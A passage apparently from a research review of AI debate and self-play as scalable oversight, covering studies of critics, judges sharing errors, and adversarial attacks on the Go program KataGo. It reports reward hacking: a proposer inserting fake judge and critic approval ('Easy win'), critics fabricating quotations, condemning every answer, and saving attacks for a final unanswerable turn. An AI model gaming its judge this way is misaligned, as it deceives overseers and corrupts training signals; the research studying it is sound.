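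In the successful pairings, the judges were about as accurate as the critics. After a debate, the Gemini judge accepted a wrong answer on 8.3% of the puzzles, the same share as the critic. The figures were 18.5% for the Opus judge and 20.2% for its critic, and 8.7% for the judge and 7.2% for the critic in the stronger Qwen pairing. The judges had learned to reject many wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted, but the flaws the critics missed seem to have limited how much the judges could improve.

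Elasky and colleagues also replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, so that the proposer, critic and judge were all the same model. When the judge was given only the answer, this raised its macro-F1 from 0.66 to 0.80. When it was also given the critic's opening, both judges scored 0.85. Debate's advantage over a consultant shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, and with a simpler judge prompt it was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. A third copy could replace much of what the critic contributed, but it added almost nothing when it had the critic's opening. This would be expected if all three copies missed many of the same errors, though ambiguous problems or faulty tests could also limit the score.

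### Why rebuttals added little

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, a judge that saw only the answer and this opening agreed in 94–99% of cases with a judge that saw the full debate. Once the judge had a specific objection to check, further argument rarely changed its verdict.

The rules also limited rebuttals. Debaters could not switch sides, so a critic that had endorsed a wrong answer could not later retract its endorsement. Both debaters spoke at the same time in each round, so each saw the other's latest speech only in the next round. A critic that had made a false objection sometimes repeated it instead of checking the proposer's reply, as with the misread grid.

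In the weakest pairing, rebuttals changed the judge's verdict on 132 of 988 problems. In 104 of these, the judge went from rejecting the answer to endorsing it, but its overall error rate barely changed.

These results concern verdicts on individual answers. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, where they give the model more varied arguments to learn from, but this experiment could not test that.

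A second supportive speaker did not adequately replace a critic, so the critic's advantage did not come simply from a second model or more text. When Elasky and colleagues had two Qwen consultants write and defend separate answers to the programming problems, this did not significantly help the stronger judge and lowered the weaker judge's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

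A judge can take a correct critique seriously and still accept the wrong answer. Suppose a judge is 95% confident in a wrong answer and cannot check the critic's objection. The Qwen3.5-122B critic rejected 73% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, so an objection from it was about 15 times as likely when the answer was wrong. The objection should lower the judge's confidence to about 55%, and the judge would still accept the answer. A judge that started at 90% would end at about 37% and reject it. A judge that shares the debaters' misconception is more likely to start at 95%.

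Checking the critic's objection may not help if the check depends on the same error as the proposer's answer. If the proposer and judge have both learned a theorem incorrectly, the judge may reject the critic's correct version because it differs from its own. A critique has a better chance of being accepted if the judge can verify it without relying on the error. For example, a judge that classifies 9 as prime can still confirm a critic's claim that 3 × 3 = 9.

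*More Convincing, Not More Correct*, by Chenyu Zhou, shows how training can exploit errors that judges share. In the study, a Qwen3-4B model trained on its own verdicts about mathematics problems, with no opposing debaters. The model's approval rate rose during training, but its accuracy without written reasoning stayed at about 20%.

Zhou then showed the wrong answers to judges that had played no part in the training:

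| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the original judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

The model had learned to make mistakes that looked plausible to several kinds of judge, including judges from other developers. The three judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, whereas independent judges with the same acceptance rates would all have accepted about 497. Requiring all three to approve an answer during training made the problem worse, raising the share of wrong answers they unanimously accepted from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in setting the reward, accepted 56% before this training and 85% afterwards.

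Training with the true answers as the reward did not produce this effect, so the judge's verdicts were probably the cause. The effect was much smaller when the model could reason and got most answers right, since it had fewer mistakes to disguise. In a repetition with a Gemma model, the effect appeared in three of five runs.

Zhou compared two ways of making a Qwen3-4B judge check answers more carefully. When the prompt told the judge to recompute the answer, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. The judge could solve about 93% of these problems, so most of its mistakes under the first method happened because the proposed answer influenced it.

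A judge that commits to its own answer first will accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake independently. This stops it from accepting errors because they look plausible, but not from accepting errors it would make itself. On programming problems, committing first helped the larger judges but made a small Qwen3-1.7B judge less reliable, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

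### Rewarding arguments that the model prefers

On moral questions, a judge usually can't check an argument by computing the answer. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested whether a model would judge moral questions better if training rewarded it for good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and had a small Gemma model write eight arguments about each from each of five ethical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism. The model then compared every pair of arguments for the same dilemma and viewpoint itself, in both orders. Training made it more likely to produce the arguments it had preferred.

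The eight competing arguments were all written from the same assigned viewpoint, and none responded to another or examined it for flaws, so this was not a debate. The writer and the judge had the same weights, which changed during training.

The model became more decisive after training. Reversing the order of the options in ambiguous moral choices changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. Its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It accepted the framing of a user's question more often, 7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%. In tests based on personal conflicts, it sided with the person telling the story about as often as before, 44.0% of the time compared with 45.3%.

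Before training, the judge seemed reasonably reliable. When it compared arguments written by people and gave the same verdict in both orders, it chose the argument that human raters preferred 78.5% of the time. Training changed how the model argued more than it improved the model's judgement. Its answers became more direct, with more words such as "must" and "should", and the judge rewarded that style. The main experiment shows that a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, but it was a single run with one small model, so it does not show how larger models would respond.

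### Human and AI judges compared

A debate between copies might work better if the judge is a person, whose mistakes may differ from the model's. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compared human and AI judges on debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The copies had opposing goals because each was assigned a side.

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten topics and recruited 507 people for their human experiments. They chose participants so that about half in each condition began with a false general belief about the topic. For example, someone who believed that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed would find a false claim about the history of such aircraft more plausible. The AI judges first answered without any assigned belief.

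| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for the human participants, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. People gained the most, but they also had the most to learn, since most of the AI judges probably knew the relevant facts already. All the AI judges except Gemma were still more accurate than the people after the debate, so the result does not show that people are better judges than AI models in general.

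The researchers then gave AI judges a false general belief in their prompts, which is closer to a judge that shares an error. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Even with Gemini as the judge, the debater defending the truth failed to convince it about four times in five. However, the prompts told the judges to answer from the assigned perspective and also to change their minds if the evidence was strong enough. Some judges may have understood the debate but followed the first instruction.

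Adding judges did not reliably solve the problem. Among people, a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Among copies of Claude Sonnet 4, no method of voting or discussion significantly improved accuracy. In panels of three copies, outnumbered judges who held the correct view gave it up during discussion 25.8% of the time, while outnumbered judges who held the false view switched to the correct one only 17.7% of the time.

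Discussion raised average accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the seven judges came from a mix of models, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% when all seven were copies of Claude. The mixed judges also had different assigned personalities, so the experiment cannot show whether the different models or the different personalities made discussion more useful.

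## What is gained by optimising both copies against each other

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, critics that had not been trained to find flaws helped the judge only when they were better than the judge at classifying answers. Reinforcement learning could make correct critiques regular rather than occasional, but it could also teach critics to win debates without finding any flaws.

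### How reward changes a critic

Suppose the proposer gives a wrong answer and the model samples eight critiques of it. Seven are vague objections that each win two of the judge's eight votes, for a reward of 0.25. The eighth identifies the flaw and wins seven votes, for a reward of 0.875. A common form of reinforcement learning compares each reward with the group's average, here 0.33. The correct critique scores 0.55 above the average, so the update makes the model more likely to write similar critiques. The vague objections score 0.08 below the average and become slightly less likely.

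If none of the eight critiques finds the flaw, the refutation gets no reward and the update reinforces whichever critique scored highest. If one vague objection won four votes because it was in capital letters, it would score 0.22 above the new average, so the model would learn to use capital letters.

The detection rate at the start of training therefore matters a great deal. Wells and colleagues held 512 debates in each of about 100 training steps, or roughly 51,200 in all. If 1% of those debates contained a particular kind of flaw, the critic would have about 512 chances to find it.

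| Detection rate at the start | Chance that a group of 8 critiques includes a correct one | Correct critiques expected in 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 26 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.5 |
| One in a million | 0.0008% | 0.0005 |

These figures assume that the critic's rate of finding the flaw stays the same. In practice, each success raises that rate, so a critic that starts at 5% should soon find the flaw much more often.

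How a developer groups the critiques also matters. Kenton and colleagues sampled several critiques of the same solution, so any difference in reward came from the critiques or from noise in the judge's votes. Wells and colleagues compared critiques of eight different solutions to the same problem, so a poor critique could score above average because the judge would have rejected the solution it criticised anyway.

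### Reaching critiques that were once improbable

Reinforcement learning changes the model gradually, and Wells and colleagues point out that these updates can lead to behaviour the original model had almost no chance of producing.

Suppose refuting a certain proof takes three unusual moves: testing a small case, computing it exactly and tracing the mismatch back to one step. If each move has a 1% chance and the three are independent, the model makes all of them once in a million attempts. But each move may also earn rewards by helping to expose easier flaws. If training on those flaws raised each chance to 50%, the full refutation would appear 12.5% of the time, even though the judge had never rewarded it.

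Optimising both copies against each other is more likely to teach the model a missing habit than a missing fact. A model that thinks 9 is prime might learn to test small factors because doing so wins debates about 91 and 119, and then notice that 3 divides 9. A model that has misremembered a theorem may have no similar way to find its error if no easier flaw gives it a reason to derive the theorem again.

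Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new reasoning abilities or mainly brings out existing ones. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared a small Qwen model before and after training on mathematics, using 120 problems from the AIME competition. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 10.0% to 19.3%, but the trained model's responses became much more alike. Sixteen of its responses began in 3.2 distinct ways, compared with 15.6 for the original model.

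The researchers then let the original model write the solutions and replaced only a few of its words with the trained model's choices. This kept most of the gain in accuracy. With 256 attempts at each problem, the mixture also solved more problems at least once than the trained model did. That experiment trained a solver on true answers, but if critics respond similarly, training could raise the average detection rate while making some rare critiques rarer.

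### An early experiment with assigned sides

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model on the kind of debates that Khan and colleagues had used, with assigned sides and a story that the judge could not read. Training on the model's own debates made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate.

Refutation seems to have contributed little to this. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, and 75% of the time after reading speeches for both answers by speakers who never saw each other's arguments. Debates with one round, in which neither side could reply, worked as well as debates with two. The trained debaters quoted the story about twice as much as they did before training, which probably helped the judge more than their replies did.

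### Selecting critiques instead of training on them

Training runs are expensive and have many settings that can go wrong. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate training, therefore used best-of-n as a cheap stand-in, which means sampling *n* outputs and keeping the one that scores best. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker Qwen model read every pair and gave a probability that the solution was right. The researchers then optimised the two sides in a nested procedure:

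1. For each solution, they calculated the judge's expected score if the critic draws *m* of the 50 critiques at random and uses the most damaging one.
2. They treated this as the solution's score, and had the proposer draw *n* solutions at random and submit the one with the highest score.
3. They calculated how often the submitted solution was right.

With *m* = 1, the critic is not optimised, and it uses the most damaging of the 50 critiques 2% of the time. A best-of-10 critic (*m* = 10) uses it 18% of the time. However large *m* is, the critic never uses a refutation that is not among the 50 critiques.

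The main experiment used 28 questions: programming problems, coloured-grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy even as the judge's approval rose. Adding a critic largely prevented this, and proposers were generally more accurate with a critic. But optimising the critic made no significant difference in any of the three domains.

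Adding a round of rebuttals raised accuracy on the programs and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Optimising the rebuttals made little difference. On the programs and puzzles, adding rebuttals raised accuracy more than giving the proposer the same amount of extra text to think with, so the improvement did not come only from more computation. On the proofs, the extra thinking worked better than debate.

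Optimising the critic may have only a weak effect partly because the unoptimised critic's score is already an average over all 50 critiques. Suppose the judge gives a right solution 0.75 whatever the critique, and gives a wrong solution 0.8 after a vague objection and 0 after a refutation. If 5 of the 50 critiques refute the wrong solution, its average is 0.72, and the proposer already picks the right one. If only one critique refutes it, its average is 0.78, and the proposer picks the wrong one. A best-of-10 critic would lower that average to 0.65 and reverse the choice.

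Optimisation would therefore help in this example only when correct critiques exist but are rare. It would also find the most damaging false objection to the right solution, which might cancel the benefit. A follow-up analysis in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's post supports this explanation. Averaging over more critiques had a large effect, while selecting the most damaging ones had little effect, except on programming problems with both critiques and rebuttals.

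The choice of questions also limits what the result implies about shared errors. The main set included only questions that Sonnet solved in 5% to 60% of eight attempts, so it must have solved each one between one and four times. This removed the questions that Sonnet always fails, where shared errors are most likely. A second set of 30 questions gave similar results, but it also left out any question that Sonnet failed in all 50 attempts. Best-of-n could not have improved accuracy on such questions anyway, because it only chooses among solutions the model has already written.

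Arcadia Alignment considers the value of optimising the critic an open question. The estimates become noisier as *m* grows, because they depend on fewer critiques. To save money, the researchers had also turned off Sonnet's hidden reasoning, so the critic had to look for flaws while writing its critique. It often raised several objections and withdrew them before it found a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust it.

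### Two critiques of wrong programs

The effect varied widely between questions. Optimising the critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, where the stronger critiques gave a specific input that would make the program fail.

In one of these problems, arc185_d, a walker starts at the centre of a tree with *N* arms, each *M* steps long, and moves at random between neighbouring points. The program has to compute the expected number of moves until the walker has visited every point. Sonnet guessed the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1) because it gave the right answer, 20, for the one sample input it checked.

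Two critiques tested Sonnet's formula on a tree with two arms of length one. The walker's first move from the centre reaches the end of one arm, and the second returns to the centre. The next move reaches the other end half of the time. Otherwise, the walker goes back to the first end and has to return to the centre and try again. If *E* is the expected number of moves still needed after the first return to the centre, then *E* = 1 + ½(1 + *E*), so *E* is 3 and the expected total is 5. Sonnet's formula is wrong because it gives 6.

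The weaker critique calculated 6 and concluded that the formula happened to work for this tree. After reading it, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The stronger critique said that the correct value was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. A correct program would have printed 5, so the stronger critique was right that the formula fails but wrong about the value, and its calculation would have "refuted" a correct program too. Rewarding this critique would reinforce the useful practice of testing small cases, but also a false calculation that happened to support the right verdict.

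On another problem, abc374_e, optimising the critic reduced accuracy. The task is to find the greatest output a factory can achieve within a budget, where each stage of production can use two types of machine. Sonnet's program used a ternary search, which repeatedly discards a third of the remaining options, to look for the cheapest mix of machines. This search works reliably only if the cost falls to a single low point and then rises.

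In the strongest critique, the critic correctly argued that rounding could break this pattern, but never found an input on which the program failed. The critic gave an example that would have supported this claim, but made an arithmetic mistake. The critic calculated the costs of using zero, one or two machines of the second type as 9, 7 and 8, which have a single low point. The actual costs are 9, 10 and 8, which rise before they fall.

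### Critics that learned to sound certain

Full training can change a critic's behaviour much more, and not always usefully. Wells and colleagues trained one Qwen model as both proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, with a weaker Llama model as the judge. In one version of the game, the critic spoke once. In the other, the proposer could reply before the critic spoke a final time.

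With the Llama judge, both versions produced more accurate solutions than training without a critic, but less accurate ones than training on true answers. With the original Qwen model as the judge, all the methods did about equally well. That judge could classify almost every solution correctly from the start, so a critic could do little to improve its judgments.

Meanwhile, the critic learned to condemn every solution, right or wrong, in harsh, emotive language. Wells and colleagues call these spurious critiques. In the longer game, the critic learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond. After about 50 steps of the longer game, the Llama judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more of the correct solutions. The Qwen judge's accuracy also fell, but more slowly.

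Even so, the proposer kept improving. It can improve as long as right solutions receive more reward than wrong ones on average. If the judge accepted 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, the proposer would lose most debates, but training would still favour right solutions.

However, a judge this easy to sway gives the critic little reason to look for flaws. Suppose a spurious critique wins 90% of the votes and a correct refutation of a wrong answer wins 95%. Finding the flaw is then worth only 0.05 more than condemning the answer without reading it closely, compared with 0.6 in the earlier worked game. Training would barely raise the detection rate, even for flaws that the critic sometimes finds.

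The results come from a single random seed, and the researchers put more effort into refining the prompts for debate than those for the version without a critic. The researchers suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides give their final statements at the same time. They had not yet tested whether such rules would solve the problem or lead the critic to a subtler trick.

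### Debate training with a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate can keep a judge reliable during training if the rules restrain the critic. They trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both proposer and critic, and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with frozen weights, as the judge. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

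The researchers held back half of the problems to measure accuracy. Only one comparison run used true answers as its reward.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-back problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic trained alongside the proposer | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between using a judge without a critic and using the true answers. This estimate combines three runs without a critic, four with a critic and one with true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate has a higher peak than the judge without a critic, but warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

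The difference was larger after the peak. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The proposer learned to insert text in which the judge or critic appeared to approve of the solution. It did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The real judge accepted one wrong solution that included an imaginary critic who could find no flaws, an imaginary judge who found the logic clean, and the words "Easy win". The judge's evaluations also became more superficial during training, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500.

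With a critic, accuracy reached its peak and stayed there. Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the verdicts are no better than chance. It accounts for both wrong approvals and wrong rejections, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic but remained stable for much longer with one. This stability matters because a developer without true answers would not know when to stop training.

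Slower learning may explain part of the delay. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. But slower learning alone would not obviously produce a higher peak.

### What those critics learned to do

The critics in the debate runs developed two main strategies. They pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which often convinced the judge. They also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex, which sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

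In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. It worked out a lower bound for part of the expression and assumed the numbers could reach it. The critic replied that at that bound, the proposer's cubic equation has only one real root, but the problem requires three. The judge checked this and ruled against the solution. In another debate, the critic invented an objection to a correct solution to a problem about geometric sequences. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

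The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. In a post about the experiment, the researchers accept that the critic may lie, because they want the proposer's first answer to survive the strongest possible attack.

That approach works only if the critic cannot win by attacking everything. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer objections, won almost every debate and caused the proposer's accuracy to collapse. The researchers therefore penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and training became stable with all three limits. They think debate training with current models leads to judge hacking by default, unless the rules restrain the debaters. A limit may also suppress useful critiques, since a subtle flaw can take more than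 150 words to explain.

A less capable judge made the problem worse. When Kenton and colleagues prevented the judge from reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than 50 words, the critic learned to fabricate quotations from the solution and to claim falsely that the proposer had misread the question. Most of its valid critiques were about copying errors. Letting the proposer respond nearly restored the accuracy that debate had achieved with the normal judge, although a response made no difference with that judge.

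The critic also stopped improving early, about 25% of the way through training, while the proposer improved until about 40%. The researchers tested this by pairing proposers and critics from slightly different points in training and checking whether later critics beat the same proposer more often.

The critic was also trained separately against solutions from a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash model, using the true answers, to test whether it had reached the limit of its ability. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The model therefore seems able to recognise more wrong answers than it can persuade the judge to reject, perhaps because the judge's votes are noisy or because the judge rarely changes its verdict. However, classifying an answer as wrong is easier than locating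 its flaw, so this result does not show how many flaws the critic could have explained.

Judge hacking may also be easier to learn than refutation because it applies to more questions. In runs with only a fifth of the training problems, gains in reward from persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than gains from solving problems correctly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, an emphatic tone could increase a critic's reward in every debate, while refuting a misremembered theorem would increase it only when that theorem came up.

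### Whether the critic needs to learn

These experiments gave different results on how much training the critic helps. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that using a frozen critic from outside the training run worked no better than using no critic, and sometimes worse. They conclude that the critic must train alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment found that a critic that was prompted but not trained provided most of the benefit.

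The two results may be compatible. A proposer that trains for many steps against a frozen critic has time to learn which mistakes the critic misses, while a best-of-10 proposer can benefit only from missed mistakes that already appear in its solutions. The outside critics also had different weights from the proposer, so the results do not show whether a frozen copy of the original model would have done better. It would be useful to train a proposer against such a copy and compare it with ordinary self-play, which Wells and colleagues say they want to do.

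In tests on factual writing and computer programs, *RLAC* (Wu et al., 2026) also found that critics that keep learning work better than fixed ones. The critic names a likely error, and an external validator checks whether the error is real. This removes much of the reward for bluffing, so the result shows what critic training can achieve when correct objections reliably win. It is less evidence of what training can achieve with a weak judge that can be misled.

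*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) proposes an intermediate design called self-disagreement. A model gives an answer, argues against it in a separate context, and then decides whether the argument was right before answering again. The current weights produce the opposing argument, so the opponent changes as the model improves. Because training never rewards the opposing argument itself, it doesn't encourage the opponent to learn tricks, but it also doesn't directly train it to find flaws it usually misses. The design also needs true answers to score the model's decisions.

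### Errors that remained after training

None of these studies separates shared errors from other errors. To do that, a researcher would have to measure how often a copy detects each wrong answer before and after training, because an overall gain in accuracy could come entirely from flaws that a copy already found half the time.

Much of what debate prevented was judge hacking. If a proposer puts fake praise from the judge in its solution, another copy could easily recognise the trick, and the proposer gains less from it when a critic can direct the judge's attention back to the mathematics. Preventing judge hacking is valuable, but it does not require a copy to notice a mistake in something it believes.

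The same is true of an experiment in which Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers on purpose. Training overcame the instruction both with and without a critic, and accuracy peaked at about the usual level. But the proposer could already identify those answers as wrong. Early in training, it sometimes wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer.

In the main experiment, the proposer still got 25.3% of the problems wrong at its peak with debate, compared with 27.4% without a critic and 22.7% when trained on true answers. The model may make some of these errors every time and others only occasionally, but the overall figures do not separate the two.

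A developer who has the correct answers can direct more of the training towards shared errors. *MADA-RL* (2026) trains a critic that reads several generators' answers and then gives its own. The main part of its training signal is twice the difference between the critic's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of generators that were right. A right answer from the critic therefore counts for 2 when every generator was wrong, 1 when half were wrong, and 0 when all were right, so the critic gets the largest reward for correcting a mistake that all the generators made. But if the critic makes the same mistake, this part of the signal is zero, and if it does so in every attempt, training has no correct answer to reinforce.

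## A weakness that self-play left in Go programs

The clearest example of an error that survived long competition between copies comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures an opponent's group of connected stones by filling all the empty points next to it, which are called its liberties.

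KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019. The version that researchers attacked in 2022 had trained on about 57 million games against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. Before it moves, KataGo searches ahead by applying the network to positions that could follow. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines. KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and it plays better than any human when it uses more than about 128 visits per move.

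### How the attack works

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a separate program to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but had no direct access to its weights. They trained the attacker as follows:

1. The attacker started with random weights and a small network of about 1 million parameters, compared with KataGo's 47 million.
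2. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.
3. To choose a move, it searched ahead as KataGo does, but used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. It began against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers moved it on to a stronger version, and later they let KataGo search more.

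The first attacker won by tricking KataGo into ending the game when KataGo was behind on points. The researchers changed KataGo's code to prevent this and repeated the procedure. The second attacker, which needed about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, found a weakness in how KataGo judges rings of stones.

The attacker places a few stones that look doomed, and KataGo surrounds them with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring and captures it. In one game, the attacker began the trap on move 20, and until move 189 KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that a beginner might find. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game like this, often until one move before it loses the ring.

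More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Yet the attacker plays Go badly, having ranked as a novice on a public server and lost to an amateur on the research team.

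Wu suspects that the network counts a group's liberties by passing information along its connected stones. In a ring, the information would keep going round, so the network would count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. In the forum discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one participant doubted that this was the whole explanation, because KataGo can solve simpler problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu replied that KataGo fails specifically when there is a large ring, which suggests that the ring is the cause. An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this. They broke a ring by changing one stone, which barely affected the real state of the game but greatly changed KataGo's estimate of who was winning.

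People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the server, without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, enough of an advantage for a human professional to beat almost anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other top programs.

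### Why self-play missed it

CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* explains that self-play gradually increases the challenge a program faces. Wang and colleagues expected this process to remove any weakness that was easy to find.

But when both players are copies, they misjudge a ring in the same way, so the owner has no reason to defend it and the opponent has none to attack it. Neither has a reason to steer the game towards a ring, and large rings are rare in normal play.

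The network learns to estimate the winner from the results of these games. Suppose that a ring the opponent could capture appears in one game in 10,000, and that the opponent tries to capture it 1% of the time. 57 million games would then contain about 5,700 such rings but only 57 capture attempts. These numbers are invented, but they show how the training data could support the mistake. If the ring nearly always survives, "this ring is safe" is an accurate prediction about games between copies, and it fails only against a player who attacks the ring.

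Search during training was probably too shallow to correct the estimate. KataGo's more thorough training searches used about 1,500 visits at that stage. Wang and colleagues examined ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits to an earlier attacker. KataGo found a winning move in two of them with 5,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. The final attacker learned to set traps that took longer to close, and in five positions from its games, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

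Self-play missed this weakness because the copies seldom attacked the ring. The judge was not at fault, since the rules of Go decide the winner without error. A copy that captured the ring would have received full credit for it. Of the four steps needed to expose a shared error, self-play failed at one that comes before judging.

### Attempts to remove the weakness

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 400 games against the retrained program at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

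Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two others. For each defended program, they trained a new attacker:

| Defence | New attacker's wins at 65,536 visits | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 27% | 13% |
| More such positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 9% |
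| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 26% |
| A different type of network | 78% | 467% |

The attackers' compute includes the training of any earlier attacker they started from. The last figure is so high partly because the researchers trained that Go program only briefly.

KataGo's own training gave it only narrow protection. One new attacker beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. After Wu added positions from the attacker's games to the training data, the attacker won only 3% against the May 2024 version. Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older attacker, using less than 1% as much computing power as KataGo's training had taken, and it won 75% using a larger, longer ring. Another attacker exploited a weakness that did not involve rings, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. It beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits, but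 did much worse when KataGo searched more.

For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo soon beat each attacker it had practised against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, but every new attacker found another kind of ring. A person can defend against all of these rings in the same way. Finding attacks took about 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them, which limited the number of rounds. The defence did make attacks harder. Two attackers that had not taken part in the rounds won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but about 5% at 4,096.

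The third defence tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program by self-play with a transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of a top human player but still misjudged rings. In one position on an 11 by 11 board, it gave White a 79.9% chance of winning when Black was winning. When the researchers broke the ring by swapping one stone, its estimate fell to 1.7%. The weakness appeared early in training and showed no sign of shrinking as the program improved.

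The transformer program also seems to have shared a weakness with early versions of KataGo, which played a notoriously difficult opening sequence badly until KataGo's developers added examples by hand. The transformer program trained without those examples, and it lost a game to the professional Ryan Li after misplaying the same opening.

Tseng and colleagues therefore consider self-play a likely cause, since playing only an identical opponent may discourage exploration. They did not train a comparable program without self-play, so they cannot rule out a more general problem with neural networks. Lack of practice cannot fully explain the weakness, because KataGo saw many ring positions during the defences and learned to handle particular kinds without learning the general rule that amateurs pick up easily.

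Later work has not settled the question. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists such attacks among the known weaknesses of self-play programs. Tseng and colleagues mention a program with both convolutional and transformer parts that copes better with rings but remains vulnerable. They did not test the larger networks that KataGo's developers began releasing in May 2024.

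Self-play does not leave an easily exploited weakness in every game. *GARIP* (2026) compared several ways of training a program against itself, then trained a new opponent against a frozen copy of each resulting program. In one board game, the program trained by plain self-play was the hardest to exploit, and the new opponent won only 25% of the time. *GARIP* attributes this to the absence of cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. KataGo, its attacker and a human amateur do form such a cycle.

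### How far the comparison with debate holds

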